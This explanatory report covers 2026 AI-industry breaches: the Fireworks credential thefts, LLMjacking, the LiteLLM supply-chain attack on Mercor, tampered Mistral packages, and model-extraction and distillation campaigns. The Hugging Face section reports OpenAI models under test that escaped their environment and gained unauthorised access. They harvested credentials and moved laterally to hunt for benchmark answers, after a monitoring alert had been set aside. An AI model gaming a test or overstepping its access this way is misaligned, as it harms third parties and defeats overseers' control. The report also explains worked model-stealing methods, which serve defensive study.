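The text of an unlabelled chat can still identify its author. Someone who asks an assistant to polish a resignation letter, for example, will probably include their name, employer and manager. Notion therefore advised affected customers to treat the transcripts as exposed and to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat. It also lets them view the affected chats in their workspaces, presumably by matching unlabelled chats against its own records, which a thief would not have.

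### Uber: 149,346 drivers' licences

Uber had set up cloud storage for Fireworks to use. It held images of driving licences, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers taken from them. On 7 October, an intruder used Fireworks' credentials to read this data.

Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, a day before the intruder arrived, but didn't tell Uber until 9 October. Uber closed the connection as soon as it was told, and could have done so before the intruder arrived if it had known on the 6th. Fireworks may have needed those days to work out which customers the stolen credentials affected. A provider can avoid that delay by warning every customer immediately, but this alarms many who have lost nothing.

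Early reports put the number of people affected at 7,870, which Stan shows is the sum of the counts in Uber's notices to South Carolina (3,430), Massachusetts (2,567) and Rhode Island (1,873). Lazzaroni (2026), in *Uber*, found the national total, 149,346, in a filing that Texas recorded on 13 November. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, reports the same number. The three states therefore accounted for about 5% of those affected. Fireworks' revised bulletin showed that investigators had discovered a larger theft, whereas the higher Uber number shows only that reporters had started with an incomplete set of filings.

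Uber's security team monitored the storage, but none of its alarms went off. Lazzaroni, citing Uber's notice to the authorities in Iowa, explains that the intruder used valid credentials and paths that Uber had already approved for its supplier. Alarms for forbidden actions would not go off in such a case, but alarms for unusual behaviour might have, for instance if they compared the volume of data or the location of the computer with Fireworks' normal pattern. If the intruder worked from inside Fireworks' network, the location would have looked normal too.

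Uber did limit Fireworks' credentials to the storage it had built for Fireworks, so the intruder could not use them to reach other Uber systems. Cursor had also limited its supplier to a single bucket, but that bucket held working credentials, whereas no one has reported that Uber lost anything but personal data. The drivers could still be harmed, since an image of a real licence could help someone pass an online identity check.

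Nobody has explained why an AI hosting company needed the licences. Stan notes that Uber referred further questions to Fireworks, which did not answer specific ones. A company that wants a model to read licences automatically needs images to give it and correct text to check its answers against. The storage held a similar mixture of images and extracted text, so the drivers' documents may have been training data, test data, or the inputs and outputs of a model in daily use. Each use would need a different amount of data. Testing a licence reader might take a few thousand images, and it would be hard to justify leaving 149,346 people's details within the supplier's reach for that purpose.

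### LLMjacking: the resale of stolen model access

Fireworks blames a criminal group that makes money from "LLMjacking", breaking into an organisation's account with a large language model (LLM) provider and selling access to it. The attacker finds a key to the account, for example in a program's settings or a public code repository. Buyers then send questions to the model through the stolen account, and the provider bills the key's owner.

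The thief in such a scheme does not take the model's weights, and the buyers lose service once the owner cancels the key. Until then, the bill can rise quickly. Google's threat researchers and its incident-response company Mandiant described the practice in early November, and Greig quotes their figures. They saw individual incidents with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off access.

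Both figures come from serious cases, because organisations hire Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong. An organisation that notices an unexplained $300 bill and cancels the key will probably never appear in Mandiant's research. Neither figure is an estimate of what the Fireworks breach cost anyone.

The motive fits the first intrusion well, since a reseller of model access would look for environment variables full of API keys. It could also explain the "unauthorized workload" on the development machines if the intruder was using Fireworks' processors to run models for paying customers, though Fireworks has not described the workload. The driving licences are harder to explain this way, but an intruder who came for keys may have copied whatever else they opened, since identity documents also sell. The tampered extension might have been meant to collect more keys from programmers' computers,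 where they are plentiful.

### One intruder or several

By mid-November, Fireworks was still investigating and had not explained how it lost the first credentials. An employee may have entered them on a fake login page, someone may have left a key in published code, or they may have come from an earlier breach elsewhere. Customers need to know the cause to judge whether Fireworks has fixed the weakness. If it has not, the thief could steal the replacement credentials in the same way.

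It is also unclear whether the same people were behind all of these breaches. According to Bloomberg's report in Claims Journal, Fireworks linked a criminal group to the early-October intrusion but named nobody for the one on 24 October. Greig reports that Fireworks described its breaches as part of a wider run of LLMjacking attacks, which is consistent with either one group or two acting separately. Cursor describes one attacker throughout its incident, from the stolen key to the extension, but does not name the attacker or date the first theft. David notes that none of the companies has confirmed that a single intrusion caused the losses at Cursor, Notion and Uber. As of 15 November, no group had claimed responsibility for the theft from Fireworks.

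The three companies' troubles probably began at Fireworks, since all three point to it and their troubles followed its own within weeks. Different intruders may still have been involved. Google's researchers found that some groups now specialise in breaking in, then hand the access to others who resell it. One group could have taken the keys from Fireworks and sold Cursor's to one buyer and Uber's to another.

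The customers' next steps depend on whether one group holds all the keys and datasets or they were put up for sale. If one group has everything, the police have a single target, and customers can take some reassurance when that group's activity stops. If the keys and datasets were sold, an unknown number of people may have copies, and the lack of further attempts at Cursor since 1 November shows only that one of them has stopped trying.

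## Shared software and model repositories: Mercor, Mistral and Hugging Face

Cursor, Notion and Uber had each picked Fireworks as a supplier and could at least ask it what had gone wrong. AI companies also depend on people they have never dealt with. Their programmers use free packages of ready-made code from public indexes, and download models and datasets from public repositories. In spring 2026 attackers tampered with such packages and reached Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI developers, and Mistral, a French developer of language models. In July a set of AI models that OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face, a repository where much of the field publishes and downloads its models.

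### From a security scanner to Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to produce material for training AI models. They might write hard questions, draft ideal answers, or mark a model's answers. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Mercor's customers.

Mercor used LiteLLM, a free package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one format. The program needs a key for each company's service, so a computer running LiteLLM probably holds many credentials.

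*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack to Trivy, a program that scans code for security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically when preparing software for release. It had not "pinned" Trivy to an exact version, so when attackers tampered with Trivy, LiteLLM ran the altered copy. Every step of the release process shared one environment, where the credentials for publishing new versions were stored as environment variables, so the scanner could read them even though it didn't need them.

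On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded a tampered version of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public index for Python packages, and a second one soon after. They bypassed the normal release process and did not change the public source code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for environment variables, database passwords, and keys to cloud storage and other computers. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The second version also included a type of file that Python processes every time it starts, so the malicious code could run on a machine even if no program there used LiteLLM.

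Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. According to an alert from NHS Digital (2026), the technology arm of England's health service, the block came at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. The difference matters because programmers download the package millions of times a day. At an even rate of three million a day, there would have been about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes and about 373,000 in the longer period, though many would be repeats by the same automated systems. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 that day to check, a period that covers both accounts.

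Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, lists more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and test programs.

People who ran LiteLLM from its official container image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, avoided the compromise because the image used pinned versions. But a user who pins a version and never updates it also misses fixes. Dholakia and Jaff therefore plan to pin versions and wait for a period before adopting each new one, so that others have time to notice problems. They are also moving from version numbers to hashes, because someone who controls the index or the account may be able to attach an existing version number to different code.

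Mercor took longer to remove its intruder than PyPI took to remove the packages. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts that it also filed in Massachusetts, someone had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. In the letter, Mercor calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", apparently confusing it with Trivy. LiteLLM had published a warning by 25 March, and it advised users to replace every credential on an affected machine. Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but it gives no date for replacing its credentials.

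### Four terabytes, or a "very limited subset"

Lapsus$, a gang known for data extortion, claimed the theft, but security researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to another group, TeamPCP. Nolan reports that TeamPCP is thought to have begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups. That division of labour would resemble the resale of access that Google's researchers described around the time of the Fireworks breach, although nobody has shown how Lapsus$ got Mercor's data.

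The gang advertised 4 terabytes. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* gives the sizes of the main items in the listing: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These add up to

939 + 211 + 3,000 = 4,150 gigabytes,

so the headline number at least matches the list. That is a check on the gang's arithmetic and not on its honesty. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reported a smaller claim by Lapsus$, of "hundreds of gigabytes". The gang published samples that appeared to include workplace messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI system. If genuine, they show that it had some of Mercor's data, but a few samples can't establish the total.

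Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026), the law firm's summary of a complaint it helped file against Mercor, gives the same sizes. The complaint takes them from public reporting, so it does not independently confirm them.

Mercor finished its investigation in June and gave a much milder account. Mercor (2026) says that the breach exposed sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its almost five million experts. It also says that the breach did not affect employee data and that it has found no sign of fraud. Its letter to each expert listed the types of data taken from that person, but these are redacted in the public copy.

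Mercor's account and the gang's could both be roughly true, because a "very limited subset" of Mercor's five million experts can still be thousands of people. By Nolan's rule of thumb, a terabyte holds about 1,000 hours of video, so 3 terabytes could be 3,000 hours. If each interview lasted 20 minutes, that would be 9,000 people, or less than 0.2% of the experts. Even the 40,000 people mentioned in one of the lawsuits would be only 0.8%.

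The 211-gigabyte user database is harder to reconcile with Mercor's statement. Divided among five million experts, it comes to about 42 kilobytes each, enough for a long CV in plain text. If Lapsus$ has it, the database could cover everyone. Mercor may be counting only experts who lost information such as a Social Security number, not those who lost a CV and an email address. Mercor has not published a definition of "sensitive" that would show whether this is so.

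### Why a marking scheme is worth stealing

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives more weight to how AI companies train their models than to the personal data. A made-up task shows why a competitor might want material revealing this, even with every name removed.

Suppose an AI company wants its model to give better advice on leases. A lawyer working through Mercor writes a question about a lease that asks for three months' notice on one page and six on another. The lawyer also writes a marking scheme: 4 points for spotting the conflict, 3 for explaining which clause is likely to prevail, and 3 for advising the tenant to give the longer notice. The training program has the model answer the question several times, and a second model marks each answer using the scheme. Say three answers score 10, 7 and 4. The average is 7, and one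 common method works out

score − average

for each answer, which gives +3, 0 and −3. The program then adjusts the weights so that answers like the first become more likely and answers like the third less likely.

A thief with the question and the marking scheme can train another model the same way without paying a lawyer. The marking scheme may be worth more than the lawyer's answer, because the answer is one example to copy, while the scheme can be used to grade any number of new attempts. A set of 10,000 such tasks would have cost $3 million if each took three hours at $100 an hour. The thief would still need a capable model and the computers to train it. The tasks also lose value as models improve, because a model learns nothing from a question if all its answers score 10 and none differs from the average.

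Instructions to the experts may also reveal when the company prefers a more cautious answer to a more useful one, or the reverse, which outsiders would otherwise have to guess from the finished model's behaviour. Thousands of new tasks about tax law would suggest that the company is planning a tax product, or that its current model is bad at tax. If some of the tasks are for testing rather than training, a leak can spoil the test, because a model trained on the answers will score well without having the skill.

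AI companies care about this kind of secrecy even when there has been no breach. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a competitor of Mercor. According to *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, by the market-research firm Sacra, Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year before pulling back, and OpenAI began winding down its work there. Sacra says such customers hand over unreleased model outputs, marking schemes and plans, and did not want a company part-owned by a competitor to hold them. They may have had other reasons too, but the timing supports Sacra's explanation.

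Nolan describes reports that the Mercor theft included customers' training material as unconfirmed. Mercor says the effect on customers was "very limited" because many of them have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. That would have kept much of the material out of the intruder's reach, but work for other customers may have been on Mercor's systems. The complaint that Hausfeld summarises also alleges that Mercor kept screenshots from software that monitored contractors' personal computers. A screenshot of someone working on a customer's platform could show the customer's question and marking scheme, even if nobody had broken into the platform.

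### Meta's suspension and the contractors' lawsuits

Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days of the breach becoming public, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) notes that Meta gave no public reason at the time. Meta probably paused because Mercor was still investigating and could not yet tell its customers what the intruder had seen, so customers risked losing more with every new task they sent.

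Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended its relationship with Mercor altogether after a security review, but Mercor claims in its June statement that all the frontier labs, meaning the developers of the most advanced models, had given it more work in recent months. Meta may have come back, or Mercor may not count it as a frontier lab. Mercor named no companies, so the statement is not good evidence that Meta returned.

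Contractors began suing on 1 April, the day Mercor confirmed the incident. HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions in the federal court for Northern California that month, and the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counted at least seven lawsuits overall by 23 April. The estimate that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people comes from one of these suits, described in ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* (2026). A Texas case names LiteLLM's maker and Delve Technologies as well as Mercor, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). That case could test whether people who distribute a package for free have a legal duty to strangers harmed by a tampered copy.

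Some of the claims concern Mercor's ordinary business more than the theft. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports allegations that Mercor shared data from contractors' computers with clients and trained AI models on recorded job interviews. The complaint on Hausfeld's page also alleges that Mercor's AI scored applicants and created profiles that the applicants could not properly see, correct or challenge. The voters in Deep Root's files were in a similar position. Hausfeld's clients have brought a claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law covering the reports on people that employers and lenders use.

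Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law. After Mercor's announcement in June, Teiss reported allegations and a denial, but no ruling or settlement.

The harm to each expert depends on what was in their files. A fraudster could use an interview recording and a passport scan to impersonate an expert on a video call, and the expert can't replace their face or voice as they would a bank card. Mercor offered two years of credit monitoring, which can detect a loan taken out in an expert's name but not this kind of impersonation. It had emailed experts in early April about an incident, but the letters telling individuals which of their data was compromised are dated 25 June, 87 days after the intruder's access ended.

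### Mistral: tampered packages and code for sale

Mistral was a victim of a supply-chain attack and, for a few hours, unknowingly helped spread it. On 11 May 2026 a worm, a program that spreads by itself, got into TanStack, a family of free packages for building websites. Such a worm typically steals publishing credentials from a programmer's computer and uses them to release infected versions of that programmer's packages, which then infect other programmers' computers. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counts 404 malicious versions of more than 170 packages. Most were on npm, the package index for JavaScript, the main programming language of websites.

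The packages included Mistral's software development kits, which connect customers' programs to its models. Mistral (2026) says that the attack involved one developer's device. The tampered JavaScript kits did no damage because they tried to start a file that did not exist. But when a customer's software loaded the tampered Python kit on a Linux computer, the kit immediately downloaded a second program that collected credentials. This program was named "transformers", like a popular package from Hugging Face, which would have made it easy to overlook.

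Mistral removed the kits within about three hours, but a company can keep installing a deleted package from its own cache. Mistral therefore told customers to look for the bad versions in stored copies and container images as well as on running machines. It did not publish how many customers ran the Python kit or lost credentials through it.

The attack also affected two OpenAI employees' devices. Apostol reports in *OpenAI Addresses TanStack NPM Supply-Chain Attack Impact* that the company found no evidence of access to user data or intellectual property. OpenAI still replaced the certificates that mark its software as genuine, and Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps.

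TeamPCP, the group linked to the LiteLLM attack, then offered Mistral's code repositories for sale. According to TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* (2026), the group wanted $25,000 and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody bought the repositories within a week. TechNadu described the claim as unverified. Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May after finding "no impact" on its global infrastructure.

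Code was on sale again in September. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that Mistral denied any new break-in and that the code looked much like the material leaked in May. If the resemblance is real, the seller could have been reselling the May files without a second theft. The resemblance also suggests that some real Mistral code had left the company by May.

The sellers' claim is compatible with Mistral's advisory. Programmers normally keep copies of the code they work on, and their computers hold credentials for fetching more. An intruder could therefore have taken repositories from the affected device, or by using its credentials, without breaking into the servers that run Mistral's models. The offer to sell the code does not prove that this happened. Mistral is in the best position to test the claim, by comparing unpublished parts of the code on sale with its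 own copies.

Neither episode has produced evidence that anyone took Mistral's weights. The sellers offered repositories, and developers generally store the weights of large models separately because the files are so big. The low price also suggests that TeamPCP didn't have anything as valuable as an unreleased model, though a thief in a hurry may sell cheaply. Theft would matter mainly for Mistral's unpublished models, since anyone can already download the open-weight ones. Stolen code could help a later thief take the unpublished weights if it contained a working key to the place where Mistral stores them.

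### Hugging Face: a search for test answers

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that anyone can download, and small web applications called Spaces. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had left the environment in which OpenAI was testing them. Fortune (2026) reports that they searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to the test, a benchmark for hacking skills. Fortune calls the benchmark ExploitGym, while The Decoder (2026) calls it CyberGym.

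Hugging Face was a sensible place to look because researchers publish many benchmarks there. The intruder's way in also depended on Hugging Face being a repository. It processes the datasets that people upload, and some datasets come with code or settings that tell a computer how to load them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset caused one of the company's processing machines to run the intruder's code. The intruder then collected credentials for the company's cloud services and moved into several internal groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face has since closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing.

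The company found unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that its services used. It did not name the datasets. On 16 July it was still working out whether any partner or customer data was affected, and it advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

Copying the public models and datasets would have harmed nobody, because anyone could already read them, but a backdoor in a popular model could have reached every organisation that downloaded it. Hugging Face reported that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. The phrase it used for its own software packages and container images, "verified clean", is stronger because it means they passed a check.

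In its disclosure, the company did not describe how it had checked the public files. To reconstruct the intruder's movements, its staff recovered a log of more than 17,000 actions and had AI agents build a timeline from it, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Investigators can use a complete log of this kind to show that the intruder never wrote to the place where a model was stored.

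Comparing the files themselves would be a separate check, and it is harder for models than for packages. After its own breach, LiteLLM downloaded 20 earlier Python releases and compared each with the source code it was built from. Model weights have no equivalent source code. The developer would have to repeat the training to reproduce them, and even then small differences in the calculation would normally produce slightly different numbers. The practical alternative is to compare the files' current hashes with earlier ones, ideally stored on a system that the intruder could not reach. Many developers who published on Hugging Face still have their original files, so they can also make this comparison themselves.

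Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Sending them to an outside provider would have created another copy to protect, and Cursor's old traces show what can happen to such a copy.

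Hugging Face's detailed analysis at the end of July, summarised by The Decoder, counted about 17,600 actions in roughly two and a half days between 9 and 13 July, or nearly 300 an hour. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds from the later findings that the models had reached a small number of the company's code repositories and obtained permission to change them. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes that had gone out to users, but the intrusion had come closer to a supply-chain attack than the first announcement suggested. The models apparently had the means to alter software, but fortunately they were looking for answers rather than trying to harm users.

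OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the incident, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. It also acknowledged that other third parties were affected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a more detailed technical report from August. The models had also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, and into one user's account at another service. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, 12 days before the first recorded action at Hugging Face, but staff on duty decided the test could continue.

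### Three losses compared

| | Mercor | Mistral | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What left or was exposed | Experts' personal data; also source code, according to the thieves | Code repositories, according to the sellers | Internal datasets, service credentials and some code repositories |
| Who was harmed | Experts; possibly customers | Possibly users of the tampered Python kit; Mistral, if the code is real | Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines and replace credentials |
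| What the company confirmed | An intruder downloaded data | One affected device and several tampered packages | The access, and OpenAI's models as its source |
| What remains unproven | The 4 terabytes; theft of customers' training material | Where the code on sale came from; any theft of weights | Exactly which datasets the models read |

Mercor's experts have the clearest claim to have been harmed. They had given the company their documents to get work, and had no say in which packages it installed. At Mistral, customers who loaded the Python kit during those three hours were probably most at risk, though the press focused on the code sale. Hugging Face's main loss, as far as anyone has shown, was the work of cleaning up.

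The evidence is also best for Hugging Face, because it and OpenAI both had records of the same events and could correct each other. For Mercor and Mistral, the only other party with such records is a criminal group trying to make a sale, which gives it a strong reason to exaggerate, while the companies have reason to use mild language. Mercor's letter confirms that somebody downloaded personal data, and it carries more weight on this point than the company's blog post because it was also filed with a state authority. Neither document gives the number of people affected.

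## Copying a model by querying it

Model extraction, the copying of a model through its answers, can work with an ordinary customer account, whereas the intruders at Fireworks and Mercor relied on stolen credentials or tampered software. The copy can be almost exact for a small predictive model but is usually an imitation for a large language model. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government accused several Chinese developers of making such imitations with millions of queries.

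### Three queries for a small model

Suppose the hospital's readmission model is a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning inputs into a probability. For a patient with inputs *x*, it returns the probability *p* for which

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*,

where *w*·*x* means multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results, and *b* is a constant. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds, which anyone who sees *p* can work out. An outsider who chose the inputs also knows *x*. Each query therefore gives one linear equation whose only unknowns are the weights and *b*. If the model has *d* inputs, *d* + 1 queries are enough, provided none of them merely repeats what the others already show.

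Say the model has two inputs, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and *b* = −1. The outsider knows the type of formula but none of these numbers, and sends the model data for three invented patients.

| Input | Score returned | Log of the odds | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.0 | *b* = −1.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.450 | −0.2 | first weight = −0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | second weight = −1.5 + 1.0 = −0.5 |

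The outsider can now score any patient on a laptop, and the hospital's log shows only three ordinary queries. Copying a model with 300 inputs would take 301 queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues described this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), and used it and related methods on models hosted by Amazon and BigML.

Rounding the scores protects the model less than one might expect. If the hospital returns whole percentages (27%, 45% and 18%), the same arithmetic gives weights of about 0.79 and −0.52 and a constant of −0.99. If it rounds to the nearest ten (30%, 50% and 20%), the results are 0.85, −0.54 and −0.85, and more queries would reduce the errors.

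The hospital could go further and return only a label, "high" for patients at 50% or more and "low" for everyone else. The outsider then looks for the points where the label flips. With the second input at 0, a patient whose first input is 0 is "low" and one whose first input is 2 is "high", so the label flips between those values. Each test at the midpoint halves the gap, so ten tests locate the flip at 1.25, to within about 0.002. With the first input fixed at 2, the same search on the second input finds a flip at 1.2. These two points determine the boundary between "high" and "low" after a little over 20 queries.

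The thief cannot recover the overall scale of the weights from labels alone. A model with weights of 1.6 and −1 and a constant of −2 gives every patient the same label as the original, although it would score the first invented patient at 12% instead of 27%. But it ranks all patients in the same order, so the thief can still recover the ranking. Hiding the scores may therefore hinder the ward more than the thief, because a nurse who sees only "high" can't tell a patient at 51% from one at 95%.

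A simpler precaution is to score only patients who exist in the record system. This would block the three invented patients, but not an employee who collects the inputs and scores of a few hundred real ones. Copying the model this way requires knowing the type of formula and how the hospital codes its inputs. A neural network can't be recovered by solving a short list of equations, so an outsider usually trains an imitation on its outputs.

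### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that an attacker can sometimes recover part of even a large model exactly. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers summarising the text so far by a table of weights, which has one row for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. This produces a score for every possible next word.

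In OpenAI's old model ada, a list of 1,024 numbers determined the scores of about 50,000 words, so those scores could not vary independently. In a toy model with three words and a list of two numbers, the three scores, plotted as a point in space, would always fall on the same plane. Somebody who collected enough points could see that they spanned only two dimensions and work out the plane's tilt, which depends on the weights in the last layer. The researchers did the same in 1,024 dimensions.

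They first needed a way to see all the scores, because OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the few most likely words. But the interface let customers add a bonus to the score of any word they wanted the model to use more. The researchers gave each word in turn a bonus large enough to place it among the most likely words, read its probability, and corrected for the bonus.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. Ada's last layer contains about 50,000 × 1,024, or roughly 51 million, numbers. The researchers also found the length of the list of numbers that GPT-3.5 Turbo passes to its last layer, but did not publish it at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering that model's whole last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries.

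The researchers could not run any of these models, because the earlier layers remained unknown. Even the last layer was not fully determined, since matching rotations of the list and the table leave every score unchanged. After the researchers told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their interfaces to make it harder to combine the bonus with the probabilities, which also affected developers who had combined them for legitimate purposes.

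### Distillation copies behaviour

In distillation, a developer writes many prompts about a skill, such as fixing faulty code, collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to make such answers more likely. This does not recover any of the stronger model's weights, and the developer's model may have a quite different design. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

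Besides supplying answers, the stronger model can grade another model's attempts. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes developers also asking the stronger model to explain its whole grading method. This explanation serves the same purpose as the marking schemes written by experts such as lawyers at Mercor. A distiller can also ask for thousands of new tasks on which to train its own model, or for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning is particularly valuable because it teaches the model a method it can apply to other problems, rather than a single result such as "42".

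A developer that only imitates a stronger model's answers will tend to stay behind that model. One that uses the stronger model to set and grade tasks has more room to improve, because its own model can try many solutions and learn from the best, including some that the stronger model would not have found. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued in September 2026 that Chinese developers who distil American models "can never get ahead of us", which is more plausible for the first method than for the second.

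### The 2026 campaigns

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that outsiders were distilling their models. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 accounts, which the company described as fraudulent. Of these exchanges, Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

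Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic identified the developers mainly from internet addresses, payment details and other data attached to the requests. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training a model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. Only Anthropic can check most of these claims against its logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It says, though, that other firms saw some of the same activity.

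In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic released still larger counts and attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives minimum counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

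| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

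DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily average is more than half of Alibaba's. Anthropic may have chosen a busy fortnight. DeepSeek's July count is about 80 times its total in the February account. DeepSeek may have queried Claude much more, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

On 8 September the US government made its own accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount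 of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the querying that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. The scale shows that the companies found distillation useful, but not how good their models would have been without it. Some of the queries may not have been for distillation. The agencies say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent to write and review its own software, as any customer might. Measuring what distillation contributed would require training a similar model without the extracted data and comparing the two.

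The three agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its own V3 and R1. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, months after R1 came out, so that entry can't be right as written. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1 and have got the end of the period wrong. The error doesn't undermine the evidence about other models or companies.

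The agencies also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference, with no direct evidence that the state directed them.

### Buying answers and stealing a model

The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's February allegations when TechInformed reported them. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment in June. Four of the six firms in the September advisory did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, according to its report published by ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

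The Chinese government answered instead. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited the country's AI to its own "self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It said that distillation was a neutral technique American companies also used, and that calling it an attack was a double standard. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times.

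Fortune (2026) raises the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. There is a serious argument that buying a model's answers and training on them is permitted. The seller is paid and still has its model. The buyer does its own training and ends up with different weights, much as a reader may learn from a textbook and then write a competing one. American developers are also in an awkward position to object, since they trained their own models on a great deal of text without asking or paying its authors.

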